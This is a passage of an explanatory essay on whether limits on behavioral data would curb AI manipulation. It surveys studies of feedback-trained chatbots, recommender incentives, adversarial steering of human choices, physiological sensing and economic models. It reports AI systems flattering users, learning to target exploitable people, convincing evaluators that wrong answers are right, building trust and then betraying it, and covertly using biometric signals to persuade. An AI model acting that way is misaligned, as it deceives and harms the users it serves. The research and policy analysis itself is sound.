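Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only that a small minority of people reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This pattern is suggestive, but outsiders can't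 tell whether the training caused those replies, and companion apps may attract more people in distress.

### Ratings in deployed chatbots

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers.

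The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test of each change alone. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it is unknown by how much. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

User reactions also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tested the new version with a small group of users, comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old version, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision. A rule that only kept ratings out of training would still have let the company use them to choose which model to release.

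*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a more deliberate use of ratings. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to give it a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn one, and combined it with two others, one for helpfulness as judged by expert annotators and one for safety. The reward model trained on Love reactions was biased against safe behavior. Removing unsafe examples with a simple classifier helped only marginally, much as filtering had fallen short with simulated users.

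The largest study of how people rate potentially harmful conversations comes from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, and two partner institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential," meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or that the person was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them, or wrote every message in a courtship, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before sending.

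A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations. People usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, so most of this isn't manipulation in the sense of a system pursuing a goal against the user. But these conversations show what kinds of answers a system would give more often if its developer trained it on users' approval.

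Sharma and colleagues examined how users had rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those where users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. These cases often included regret, for example over sending a message the AI had written. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but rewarding high ratings may reinforce harm that goes unnoticed.

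Users in the study rated answers without seeing alternatives, so it does not show that they preferred the worrying answers to better ones. It also covers only one company's product and only users who chose to leave a rating. Sharma and colleagues also tested the next step, from ratings to training, and got a more reassuring result. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had a standard Anthropic reward model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies had little effect on the share of disempowering answers. The reward model had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and this mix of aims seems to have offset whatever bias raw ratings would have introduced, without making the answers less disempowering.

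### Recommenders that change their users

Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose videos, posts and products, before they studied it in chatbots. Whether a recommender gains by changing its users' tastes depends on the length of time over which it is trained to maximize its score. Suppose someone with varied tastes gives a feed an average score of 0.6 a week. Showing the person mostly outrage lowers the score to 0.5 in the first week but raises it to 0.8 in later weeks, because the person comes to want more of it. Leaving the person's tastes alone scores higher over one week, but over four weeks it yields a total of 2.4, compared with 2.9 for changing them.

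*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Williams and colleagues build on, studied this incentive in simulations. It proposed predicting, before a new recommender is released, how it would shift people's preferences, and penalizing shifts that go too far. This safeguard itself needs behavioral data, because the model that makes the predictions is trained on records of past behavior. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing remedy of this kind is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

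*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a related incentive for companies that sell predictions about their users. The error of a prediction is y − ŷ, where y is what the person does and ŷ is what the company predicted. Statisticians normally treat y as fixed and try to improve ŷ with better models and more data, but a platform can also reduce the error by changing y. If it predicts that someone will buy running shoes and then sends that person reminders and discounts, the prediction is more likely to come true, even though the platform understands the person no better.

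This is worse when the predicted outcome is bad. In one of Shmueli and Tafti's examples, an app that helps people relax buys predictions of which users are at high risk of stress, and the platform selling them could make the predictions more accurate by making those users more stressed. Shmueli and Tafti offer a mathematical framework but no evidence that any platform has done this. Still, their argument is a reason to be careful with claims that more data has improved a company's predictions, since some of the improvement could come from influencing users.

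### Steering people with a model of their choices

A chatbot company gathers reactions to its own product, but records of people making ordinary choices can also be enough to learn how to steer other people, as Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network to imitate how people had behaved in a simple game. They then trained a second program to influence that network, which it could do thousands of times without human participants. Finally, they had the second program play against new people.

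In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, an AI program decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it was designed to make people prefer one of them. The program had learned from the choices of 484 earlier players. It got 157 new players to pick the target square 70% of the time, mostly by assigning the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose it.

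The records of human behavior made a large difference. The researchers had also built a program to exploit a standard learning algorithm instead of people. Against the model that imitated human players, that program achieved 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the program trained on human choices.

In a second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program had no information about the player and could only choose when the rare shapes would appear. Players still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random.

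In the third game, a person could invest money with the program, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. The version that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained on the same records to divide the earnings evenly, also succeeded.

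These were simple games with small stakes, and getting someone to click on the left square is very different from changing their vote. *Learning to Lie* (2025) extended the approach to teams of people working with an AI assistant. The assistant helped honestly for ten rounds, then used a model of human behavior to mislead the team for fifteen. Teams scored lower than expected from their first ten rounds, and a model learned from data did more damage than one based on psychological theory. The study had only 25 teams, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

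### What a rule would have to cover

None of this training requires anyone's name. The Meta reward model learned from a conversation, a reply and a yes-or-no label. Dezfouli and colleagues published anonymized data on their players' choices, and the program that timed the rare shapes had no information about the person using it. Anonymizing the data does not stop a person's reaction from being used as the training target, which is what makes the training harmful.

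Collecting less of the same data may not help much either. In most runs, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round and used about ten as positive examples and ten as negative. Real ratings are noisier, so a company would need more of them, but a company with a popular chatbot could discard nearly all of its ratings and still have enough.

A complete ban on logging reactions, including anonymous ones, would stop companies that obey it from training on their users' reactions, but they could still use substitutes. The usual substitute is paid annotators. They are harder to exploit individually because the model generally has no information about who will judge its answer, although it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Developers can also use simulated users. In the experiments with exploitable minorities, a chatbot trained this way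 learned targeted manipulation without any ratings from real people.

Limiting records also conflicts with improving the training target. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Sharma and colleagues likewise recommend research on training that accounts for long-term outcomes. A company can store a thumbs-up without knowing whose it is, but to learn whether someone regretted the advice a month later, it usually has to link records about the same person over time. Training for longer-term outcomes could also make manipulation more rewarding, as in the example of the feed. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show whether this happens.

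Reactions also help companies discover problems. User feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored in the two days before it decided to withdraw its update. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which is the only reason Sharma and colleagues could see that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among the rated ones during 2025. They could not determine why. A ban on collecting reactions would remove this evidence along with the training data. Regulators could preserve it by banning only the use of reactions as a reward, but they would then have to check what companies do during training. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers clicks, return visits and renewed subscriptions, which can serve as rewards just as well as a thumbs-up.

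## Influence without a stored profile

Even if a company deleted every profile and stopped logging reactions, its chatbot could still draw on what the model has learned about people in general and what a new user reveals during the conversation. If this information is enough to manipulate someone, limits on collecting behavioral data will do little to prevent it.

### What a model knows about strangers

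In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. The text includes sales manuals, advice columns, novels and many arguments between strangers. Knowing how people respond to blame, flattery or a deadline makes such text easier to predict, so the model picks up some of that knowledge. The model can then apply what it learned to a user who has never posted anything.

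*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much pretraining teaches a model about people's choices. The researchers assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The resulting model, Centaur, assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made (a geometric average, converted from the log-likelihoods in the article). Models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments averaged about 57%, and Llama without the extra training about 56%. Llama was therefore nearly as good as the specialist models before any training on Psych-101, although it could read each person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

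The extra training took about five days on a single graphics processor, and what Centaur learned carried over to unfamiliar settings. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur also predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets that was not in its training data. The training data came from psychology experiments, so a limit on tracking customers would not have prevented Centaur's development.

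Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models. On two of the tasks, it did so even when given only the sequence of choices. It may be relying on surface patterns, such as how often people repeat their last answer, though it did better with the full text. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

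A manipulator does not need to explain how the mind works. The program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer people's choices needed only a network that imitated those choices. A model that learns only surface patterns is a bigger problem for a manipulator, because a habit people show in a laboratory game may not appear when they choose a pension. None of these papers tested whether Centaur could help influence anyone.

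### How much a file adds to a general model

Researchers have also measured how much better a model predicts people when it has information about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics including their childhoods and arrests in the family. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

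Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions to build "digital twins," language models prompted to answer as a particular person would. They compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies, on matters such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

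| What the prediction used | Park, Zou and colleagues: answers matched | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Detailed personal information | 72.8% (interview and survey) | 0.748 (500 answers) | 0.20 |
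| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | not measured | not measured |

In the second study, a model given no information about the individual achieved almost nine-tenths of the total improvement over random guessing. The 500 answers added no significant accuracy beyond demographics, though they helped the model tell people apart. In the first study, personal information added more than 12 points. The questions probably explain part of the difference. The first study's survey asked about attitudes, and the interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The digital twins in the second study had to predict reactions to situations further removed from anything the people had been asked.

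Personal information helped least in predicting what people would do, which is what a manipulator usually wants to know. Park, Zou and colleagues also had their participants play five economic games for real money. Predictions based on the interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those based on demographics, and neither was more accurate than guessing the average choice.

General models can also work without anyone's individual record. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that can run on a laptop and whose developers used no interviews or individual training records. It correctly predicted which way groups differed on opinion questions 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than two Claude models. Such group-level predictions are often enough for an advertiser or a campaign to choose between two messages.

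### When other people's data is enough

The forum objection is that a careful person gains little unless similar people are careful too. Economists call this a data externality, meaning that one person's decision to share data reveals something about others, who have no say in it.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a mathematical model of the problem. A platform wants to estimate a trait X of each user, and each user's data consists of the trait plus random noise. The "leaked information" about a user is the amount by which data reduces the platform's average squared error:

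I = σ² − E[(X − x̂)²]

Here σ² is the variance of the trait, which is the error the platform would make with no data, and x̂ is its best estimate from the data it has. Suppose Anna and Ben have traits with a correlation of 0.9, and that the trait and the noise both have a variance of 1. The formula then gives these values for Ben:

| Who shares data | Leaked information about Ben |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
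| Only Ben | 0.50 |
| Only Anna | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.63 |

If Anna keeps her data private, Ben can prevent the whole leak by doing the same. Once she shares, his refusal reduces the leak only from 0.63 to 0.41, about a third. He then has less reason to refuse, so the platform can get his data for less than half of what it would otherwise have to offer. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, two users' data is almost perfectly correlated, and the platform gets both users' data for almost nothing, however much one of them values privacy. People's willingness to give data away is therefore weak evidence that they don't mind sharing it.

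*The Economics of Social Data* by Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) separates what a firm can learn from other people from what it can learn only from the person. In one version of the model, the amount a consumer would pay for a product is

w = θ + θᵢ

where θ is common to all consumers and θᵢ is particular to consumer i. As more people share data, each person contributes less to the firm's knowledge of the common part. This part corresponds to a general model of people, and the individual part to a profile. When consumers look alike to begin with, the data company in this model prefers to collect anonymous data, because it can learn about the market more cheaply that way. Anonymity would therefore protect the individual part and leave the common part available.

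This is an argument against relying on individual choice, but a weaker objection to a law, which can stop Anna's data from being collected as well as Ben's. Acemoglu and colleagues find conditions under which closing the data market would leave people better off, while competition between platforms may make matters worse. The harm in their model, though, is a loss of privacy, not manipulation.

They also propose a less drastic remedy, which VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* explains in plain language. Users would give their data to an intermediary, which would remove whatever reveals something about people who had not shared theirs and pass the rest to the platform. If this worked, it would limit general models in a way that removing names does not. But the authors call the mechanism "suggestive," and someone would have to make sure the intermediary could be trusted with the complete data.

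### Diminishing returns, and data that expires

Companies already hold so much data that a new limit may come too late. Suppose each record about a person is a weak clue to some fixed trait, and n records reveal n/(n + 100) of what there is to know about that trait. The numbers are invented, but noisy measurements of a fixed quantity produce a curve of this shape.

| Records held | Share of the trait revealed |
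|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

If a company already has 1,000 records about someone, a ban on collecting another 1,000 leaves it at 91% instead of 95%. For someone with no records yet, such as a child, the same ban keeps the company at zero instead of 91%. Limits also achieve more when they take effect before a new kind of sensor becomes common.

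The interviews show a similar pattern. When Park, Zou and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth provided about three-quarters of the full interview's improvement over predictions from demographics.

The curve assumes that the trait never changes. People change jobs, fall ill and lose interest in things, so old records gradually stop being useful. If only the latest 300 records still applied, a company that kept collecting would stay at 75%, while one that had to stop would slowly fall towards zero. A ban that seems useless in its first month could therefore matter after several years. This argument is stronger for profiles than for general models, since how people respond to flattery or a deadline probably changes much more slowly than one person's plans do.

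Public text also mostly leaves out private moments, such as the messages people send while deciding whether to leave a marriage or what they search for during a panic attack. A model may learn about such moments mainly from novels and later retellings. Private records would show what people did and which words changed their minds, so keeping these records out of training could leave a real gap in a general model's knowledge. None of the studies above measured the size of that gap. The interviews suggest that private data is worth protecting, because they improved Claude's predictions well beyond what it achieved with demographics and pretraining alone.

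### Reading a person from what they type

A chatbot can also make up for a missing profile by drawing conclusions from the conversation itself. Park, Zou and colleagues tested this by having Claude use only interview transcripts to estimate people's scores on the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists most often measure. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the real scores, and 0.80 when it was given only a fifth of each transcript, about 1,300 words on average.

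These correlations overstate the estimates' precision, because demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.73. On the five-point personality scale, the estimates from interviews were off by 0.57 points on average. Giving everyone the average score would have been off by 0.65, and people's own scores shifted by 0.30 when they repeated the test two weeks later. Compared with using the average score, the interviews therefore achieved about a quarter of the error reduction that could be expected at best. A request for a recipe probably reveals much less about someone than the same number of words about their childhood.

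Claude relied mostly on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the speaker's style, lowered the correlation only to 0.82. Software that disguised a user's writing style would therefore offer little protection.

Models can also adapt to such clues without being told to. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models clues about a user's age, gender or ethnicity, then asked for advice or help with writing. Some clues were explicit, while others were only a name or an earlier conversation. Gemma 3 27B, for example, answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user and when the user had a typically male name, but answered differently when the name was typically female. Explicit statements had stronger effects than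 subtle clues. Different clues to the same trait often led to different patterns of bias, so a manipulator could not depend on the models to react consistently.

### Heart rate and pupil size

Some live signals come from the body, and people have little control over them. *Sensed but Not Told* tested whether a chatbot could use these signals to persuade. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. Each person had four spoken conversations, lasting six to eight minutes, with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held.

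In two of the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of the person's heart rate and pupil size with each reply. It was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

| Outcome | Sensing on | Sensing off |
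|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before disclosure, on a 7-point scale | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which the person moved towards the chatbot's position | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations after which the person moved away from it | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |

The 1.42-point difference in perceived persuasiveness is large (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Opinions moved an extra 0.57 points on a 7-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the true effect on opinions could be very small. The sample came from a single university, and each conversation was about a different topic.

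The extra instructions make the result harder to interpret, because a chatbot told to think about someone's emotions and choose its tone might be more persuasive even without a sensor. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which could account for some of the effect. In a preliminary test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had the instructions alone. This suggests that the signals changed what the chatbot wrote, but not that they made it more persuasive. An experiment that gave the chatbot the same instructions with someone else's heartbeat would separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions.

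Telling people about the sensing may have offered some protection. After the disclosure, the advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could have had the same effect. The disclosure also did not clearly reduce how much people's opinions moved. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

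### Signals that disappear and signals that stay

A rule about storing data would miss most of this influence. For example, a headset can measure a person's pulse while they answer a chatbot, software can reduce the measurements to a few numbers, and the chatbot can use those numbers to write its next reply. The company could then delete the data before the person had finished listening. It would keep no profile, so a regulator who inspected its databases the next day would find nothing.

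A ban on collecting data could still work for pulse and pupil data, because a chatbot can hold a conversation without them. But a chatbot needs the words a person types in order to answer, so a rule covering those words would have to govern what the system does with them, as proposals to ban live feedback loops would.

Inspectors would also need evidence of what had happened. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends that systems log which signals the model received, when it received them and which instructions applied. The log could omit the heart rate itself, but it would still record when and how a company had monitored someone. Deleting everything immediately would protect privacy better but make covert manipulation harder to detect.

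Chatbot memory turns some live signals into a profile. During a conversation, the system normally resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, so the model can use something the person said twenty minutes ago. The next conversation starts without those messages unless the chatbot has a memory feature, which saves old messages or notes about the user and adds them to later prompts.

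The notes can contain conclusions as well as facts. Suppose that someone hesitates whenever a chatbot mentions money, and the system saves the note "anxious about debt." Even if the company deletes the voice recording, the note will still influence conversations months later. A rule that covered only raw recordings would not apply to the note. A limit on storage can cover it if inferences about a person count as data about that person, and the user can then ask to see or delete it. Ordinary limits on profiles therefore begin to apply again once a system saves notes about its users.

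### Whether inference makes data rules pointless

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the view of some privacy scholars that AI can infer "everything from everything" and that protecting particular kinds of data, such as health or religion, therefore no longer makes sense. They argue that many famous inferences are much weaker than they look, because researchers take whatever data is easy to get and attach a complicated concept to it. They call this "conceptual overfitting."

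In one example, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to predict the results from the colors in their social media photographs. A clinician would diagnose depression by combining interviews, medical history and examinations, with the questionnaire as only one aid. Another study inferred a type of movement from a phone's motion sensor, then an emotion from the movement, so errors in the first step carried over to the second. A high accuracy score means little if the label a model predicts is a poor measure of the thing it names.

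This criticism matters less for manipulation than for diagnosis. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could target people by their favorite color, which has no conceptual connection with being easy to exploit. A company selling something doesn't need to know whether a customer is depressed, only whether sad photographs correlate with late-night purchases. But if the correlation is weak, the company will often target the wrong people.

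Engelmann and Nissenbaum's second argument doesn't depend on how accurate the inferences are. They accept that AI seriously weakens rules based only on the type of data, and they propose judging each flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and the conditions under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this approach contextual integrity, and its test is whether a flow serves the purposes of its setting. American health privacy rules already work partly in this way, since they specify who may receive medical information and what recipients may do with it.

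Such a rule could let the headset use pupil measurements to focus the display but forbid it to pass them to a chatbot that is trying to change the wearer's mind. The rule would apply even if the company deleted the measurements within a second, and even if a model could infer the wearer's mood in some other way. It would be much harder to apply to a general model of people, because such a model already contains patterns from millions of people when it is first used with a stranger, and no one has passed on any information about that stranger.

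## When more data leaves users worse off: an economic model

A company that can manipulate its users will do so only if this is more profitable than serving them well. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of that choice. In the model, a platform can use the same data to steer people away from bad products or towards them. Its choice depends largely on how long people take to notice that a product they bought is bad.

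### Products that look better than they are

The platform offers a user one product at a time, and the user pays for as long as they keep using it. Suppose the products are language-learning apps with a monthly subscription. A good app is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth 0. The user doesn't know which kind they have and can find out only by using it.

Some bad apps are "glossy," meaning that they hide their faults for a while. A glossy app might hand out badges and easy early wins, so that someone who is learning no Spanish feels they are making progress. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ months on average. After that, the user discovers the faults at a rate γ, which takes another 1/γ months on average. If a bad app isn't glossy, the user can start discovering its faults immediately. Good apps have no faults to discover.

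The user knows that some bad apps are glossy and allows for it, but each month without a bad experience still makes them more confident that the app is good, and the platform raises the price to match. Suppose half of all apps are bad, half of the bad ones start out glossy, γ is 1 and ρ is 0.1. If nothing goes wrong, the user pays 0.50 at the start and 0.66 after two months, even for a worthless app.

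Before AI, neither the platform nor the user can see the gloss. The platform offers whichever app the user thinks is most likely to be good, and moves on to the next when faults appear. The user breaks even on average, because the price equals the actual probability that the app is good.

With AI, the platform knows which apps started out glossy. It infers this from the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar users, so one person gains little by withholding their own data (the data externality again). The user doesn't realize that the platform knows this, and so infers nothing from which app the platform offers.

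### How long a bad app goes unnoticed

The chance that a user has still not discovered a glossy app's faults after t months is

P(t) = (γe^(−ρt) − ρe^(−γt)) / (γ − ρ)

The platform compares this with the chance that a user would still be paying for an app without gloss. In the example, such an app has a two-thirds chance of being good, because its lack of gloss rules out half of the bad ones. With γ = 1, the chances are as follows.

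| Months of use | Bad app whose gloss lasts ten months on average (ρ = 0.1) | Bad app whose gloss lasts six days on average (ρ = 5) | App without gloss, quality unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 46% | 79% |
| 2 | 89% | 17% | 71% |
| 5 | 67% | 1% | 67% |
| 10 | 41% | under 1% | 67% |

Two apps that the user thinks equally well of start at the same price. The platform then earns more from the one that keeps the user satisfied as the price climbs. When gloss lasts ten months, an app the platform knows is worthless has an 89% chance of still earning money after two months, compared with 71% for an app that is probably good. If gloss lasts six days, the worthless app's chance drops to 17%, so the platform earns more by steering the user away from it.

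The long-lasting gloss loses its lead after about five months, so a platform that cares enough about later income might still prefer the better app. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, however patient the platform is, it will favor the glossy product if ρ is small enough, even over one the user considers somewhat more likely to be good. They call this the manipulation effect. If ρ is large enough, a "helpfulness effect" dominates, and the platform favors the alternative even when the user considers the glossy product somewhat more likely to be good.

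### When data helps and when it harms

The platform always earns more with the extra information. When gloss is short-lived, users gain too, because the platform uses that information to keep them away from bad products. This matches the usual argument for data collection, that it lets companies recommend things people will like.

When gloss lasts, users lose more than the platform gains. If it never wears off, a user pays forever for a worthless app and never tries the good one that the platform would otherwise have offered.

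A larger catalog makes this worse, even though having more apps would normally help by providing more replacements when one fails. In the example, each app has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy app to offer is 44% with two apps and 94% with ten. The proof requires long-lasting gloss, a catalog that is already large enough, and a user who has a similar opinion of all the products, so that a glossy one can easily replace a better one.

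A limit on data that kept the platform from learning about gloss would return users to breaking even, leaving them better off where gloss lasts and worse off where it fades quickly. Limits are therefore most useful where people discover their mistakes late, as with a pension, a degree course or a credit card with delayed charges, and least useful for things like headphones, which people can judge within a day. Much of the advice people seek from chatbots, on careers, health or money, also takes a long time to prove wrong. By the same reasoning, an alternative to limiting data could be to make faults visible sooner, for instance through independent testing.

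### Users who suspect nothing

The harm in this model depends on users not realizing what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that wary users could treat any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would then be unable to use its information at all, even to help them.

An experiment with chatbots suggests that most people are not so wary. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose a book from it. With a search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias.

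When the researchers told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored," 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar then fell by only about five percentage points. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse than the others on average. The experiment supports the assumption that people fail to notice steering, but it doesn't show that the steering harmed them.

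Knowing how a platform works does not always help users, even those who reason about its motives. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that decides which of two products to show first and earns more from one of them. If users don't know how it decides, it can put the more profitable product first. If they do know, they can infer something from the order. When these informed users think the more profitable product has a moderate chance of suiting them, the platform shows it first more selectively, and they benefit. When they think it is unlikely to suit them, the platform may show the less suitable product first to prompt them to keep looking, and users with no time to look further end up with that product.

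Data can harm even users who understand their own weaknesses. *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models people who know that they have poor self-control. Sharing data helps them find things they want but also exposes them to sellers of things they can't resist. They can opt out, as under the GDPR, but other people's data still helps sellers guess who they are. In a simulation where companies use accumulated data to improve their products, the right to opt out reduced the welfare gap between people with strong and weak self-control by 13.8%, compared with full sharing. It also reduced total welfare by 15.5%, because sellers of ordinary goods had less data too.

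### One platform, and data that reveals only gloss

The platform in the gloss model has no competitors. If users could leave for a more honest platform, manipulation might be less profitable, but users would first have to notice the manipulation. Makhdoumi, one of the model's creators, says in the Fuqua School of Business's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that competition could even worsen the problem, since a user who joins several platforms gives each of them the same data to exploit.

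The model also assumes that data reveals gloss perfectly but doesn't directly reveal quality. Since only bad products can be glossy, the platform still learns that every glossy product is bad. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the main results also hold if the platform's estimates contain errors, if it can observe quality itself, or if good products can be glossy too but are less likely to be. Knowing more about quality therefore doesn't make a platform honest, because its income depends on what users believe about a product while they are paying for it.

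### A rival model in which targeting raises prices

*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models advertising that directly raises what people are willing to pay, with no learning involved. Larger changes cost more to produce. One seller then sets a single price for everyone.

In the paper's main example, consumers' original valuations of a product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the seller's most profitable price, and its other two columns follow from the example's assumptions. Consumers' gain is measured against what the product was worth to them before they saw any advertising.

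| Advertising | Price | Share of people who buy | Consumers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| The same for everyone | 0.57 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Targeted at individuals | 0.82 | 82% | −0.19 |

Normally a seller who raises the price loses customers. With targeting, the seller can charge 0.82 and advertise only to people who value the product between 0.18 and 0.82, raising each person's valuation just enough to make them buy. These people pay more than the product was originally worth to them. Those who valued it at more than 0.82 would have bought anyway, but now they pay a higher price.

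The harm here doesn't depend on how late people discover their mistakes, so limits could be valuable even for products whose faults show immediately. But it counts as harm only when judged by people's original valuations. If advertising makes people enjoy a product more, as some economists argue, those who buy because of it may not be worse off.

The two models also differ in which data matters. Dai and Koh's seller has to know what each person would pay, the kind of information a profile contains. The platform in the gloss model needs to know how a product affects people of a certain type, which it can learn from other users' reactions. A ban on individual profiles would therefore address the harm from targeted pricing power much more directly than the harm from gloss.

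A ban on targeting would undo only part of the harm in Dai and Koh's example. The seller would go back to advertising equally to everyone. Consumers would then gain 0.08 instead of losing 0.19, but that is still less than the 0.125 they would gain without advertising. Limiting both whom the seller may target and how far it may raise their valuations could do better than a ban on targeting, and could even push the price below 0.50. But to set those limits, a regulator would need to know how much people valued the product before the advertising.

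### What a regulator would need to know

Regulators face a similar problem with gloss. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the model, expresses doubt that they could design suitable rules without access to the platform's detailed information. It considers limiting the size of platforms, since manipulation grows with the number of products, but says this may be "too blunt a tool." It also questions whether telling users about manipulation would change their behavior much. The e-book experiment has since strengthened that doubt.

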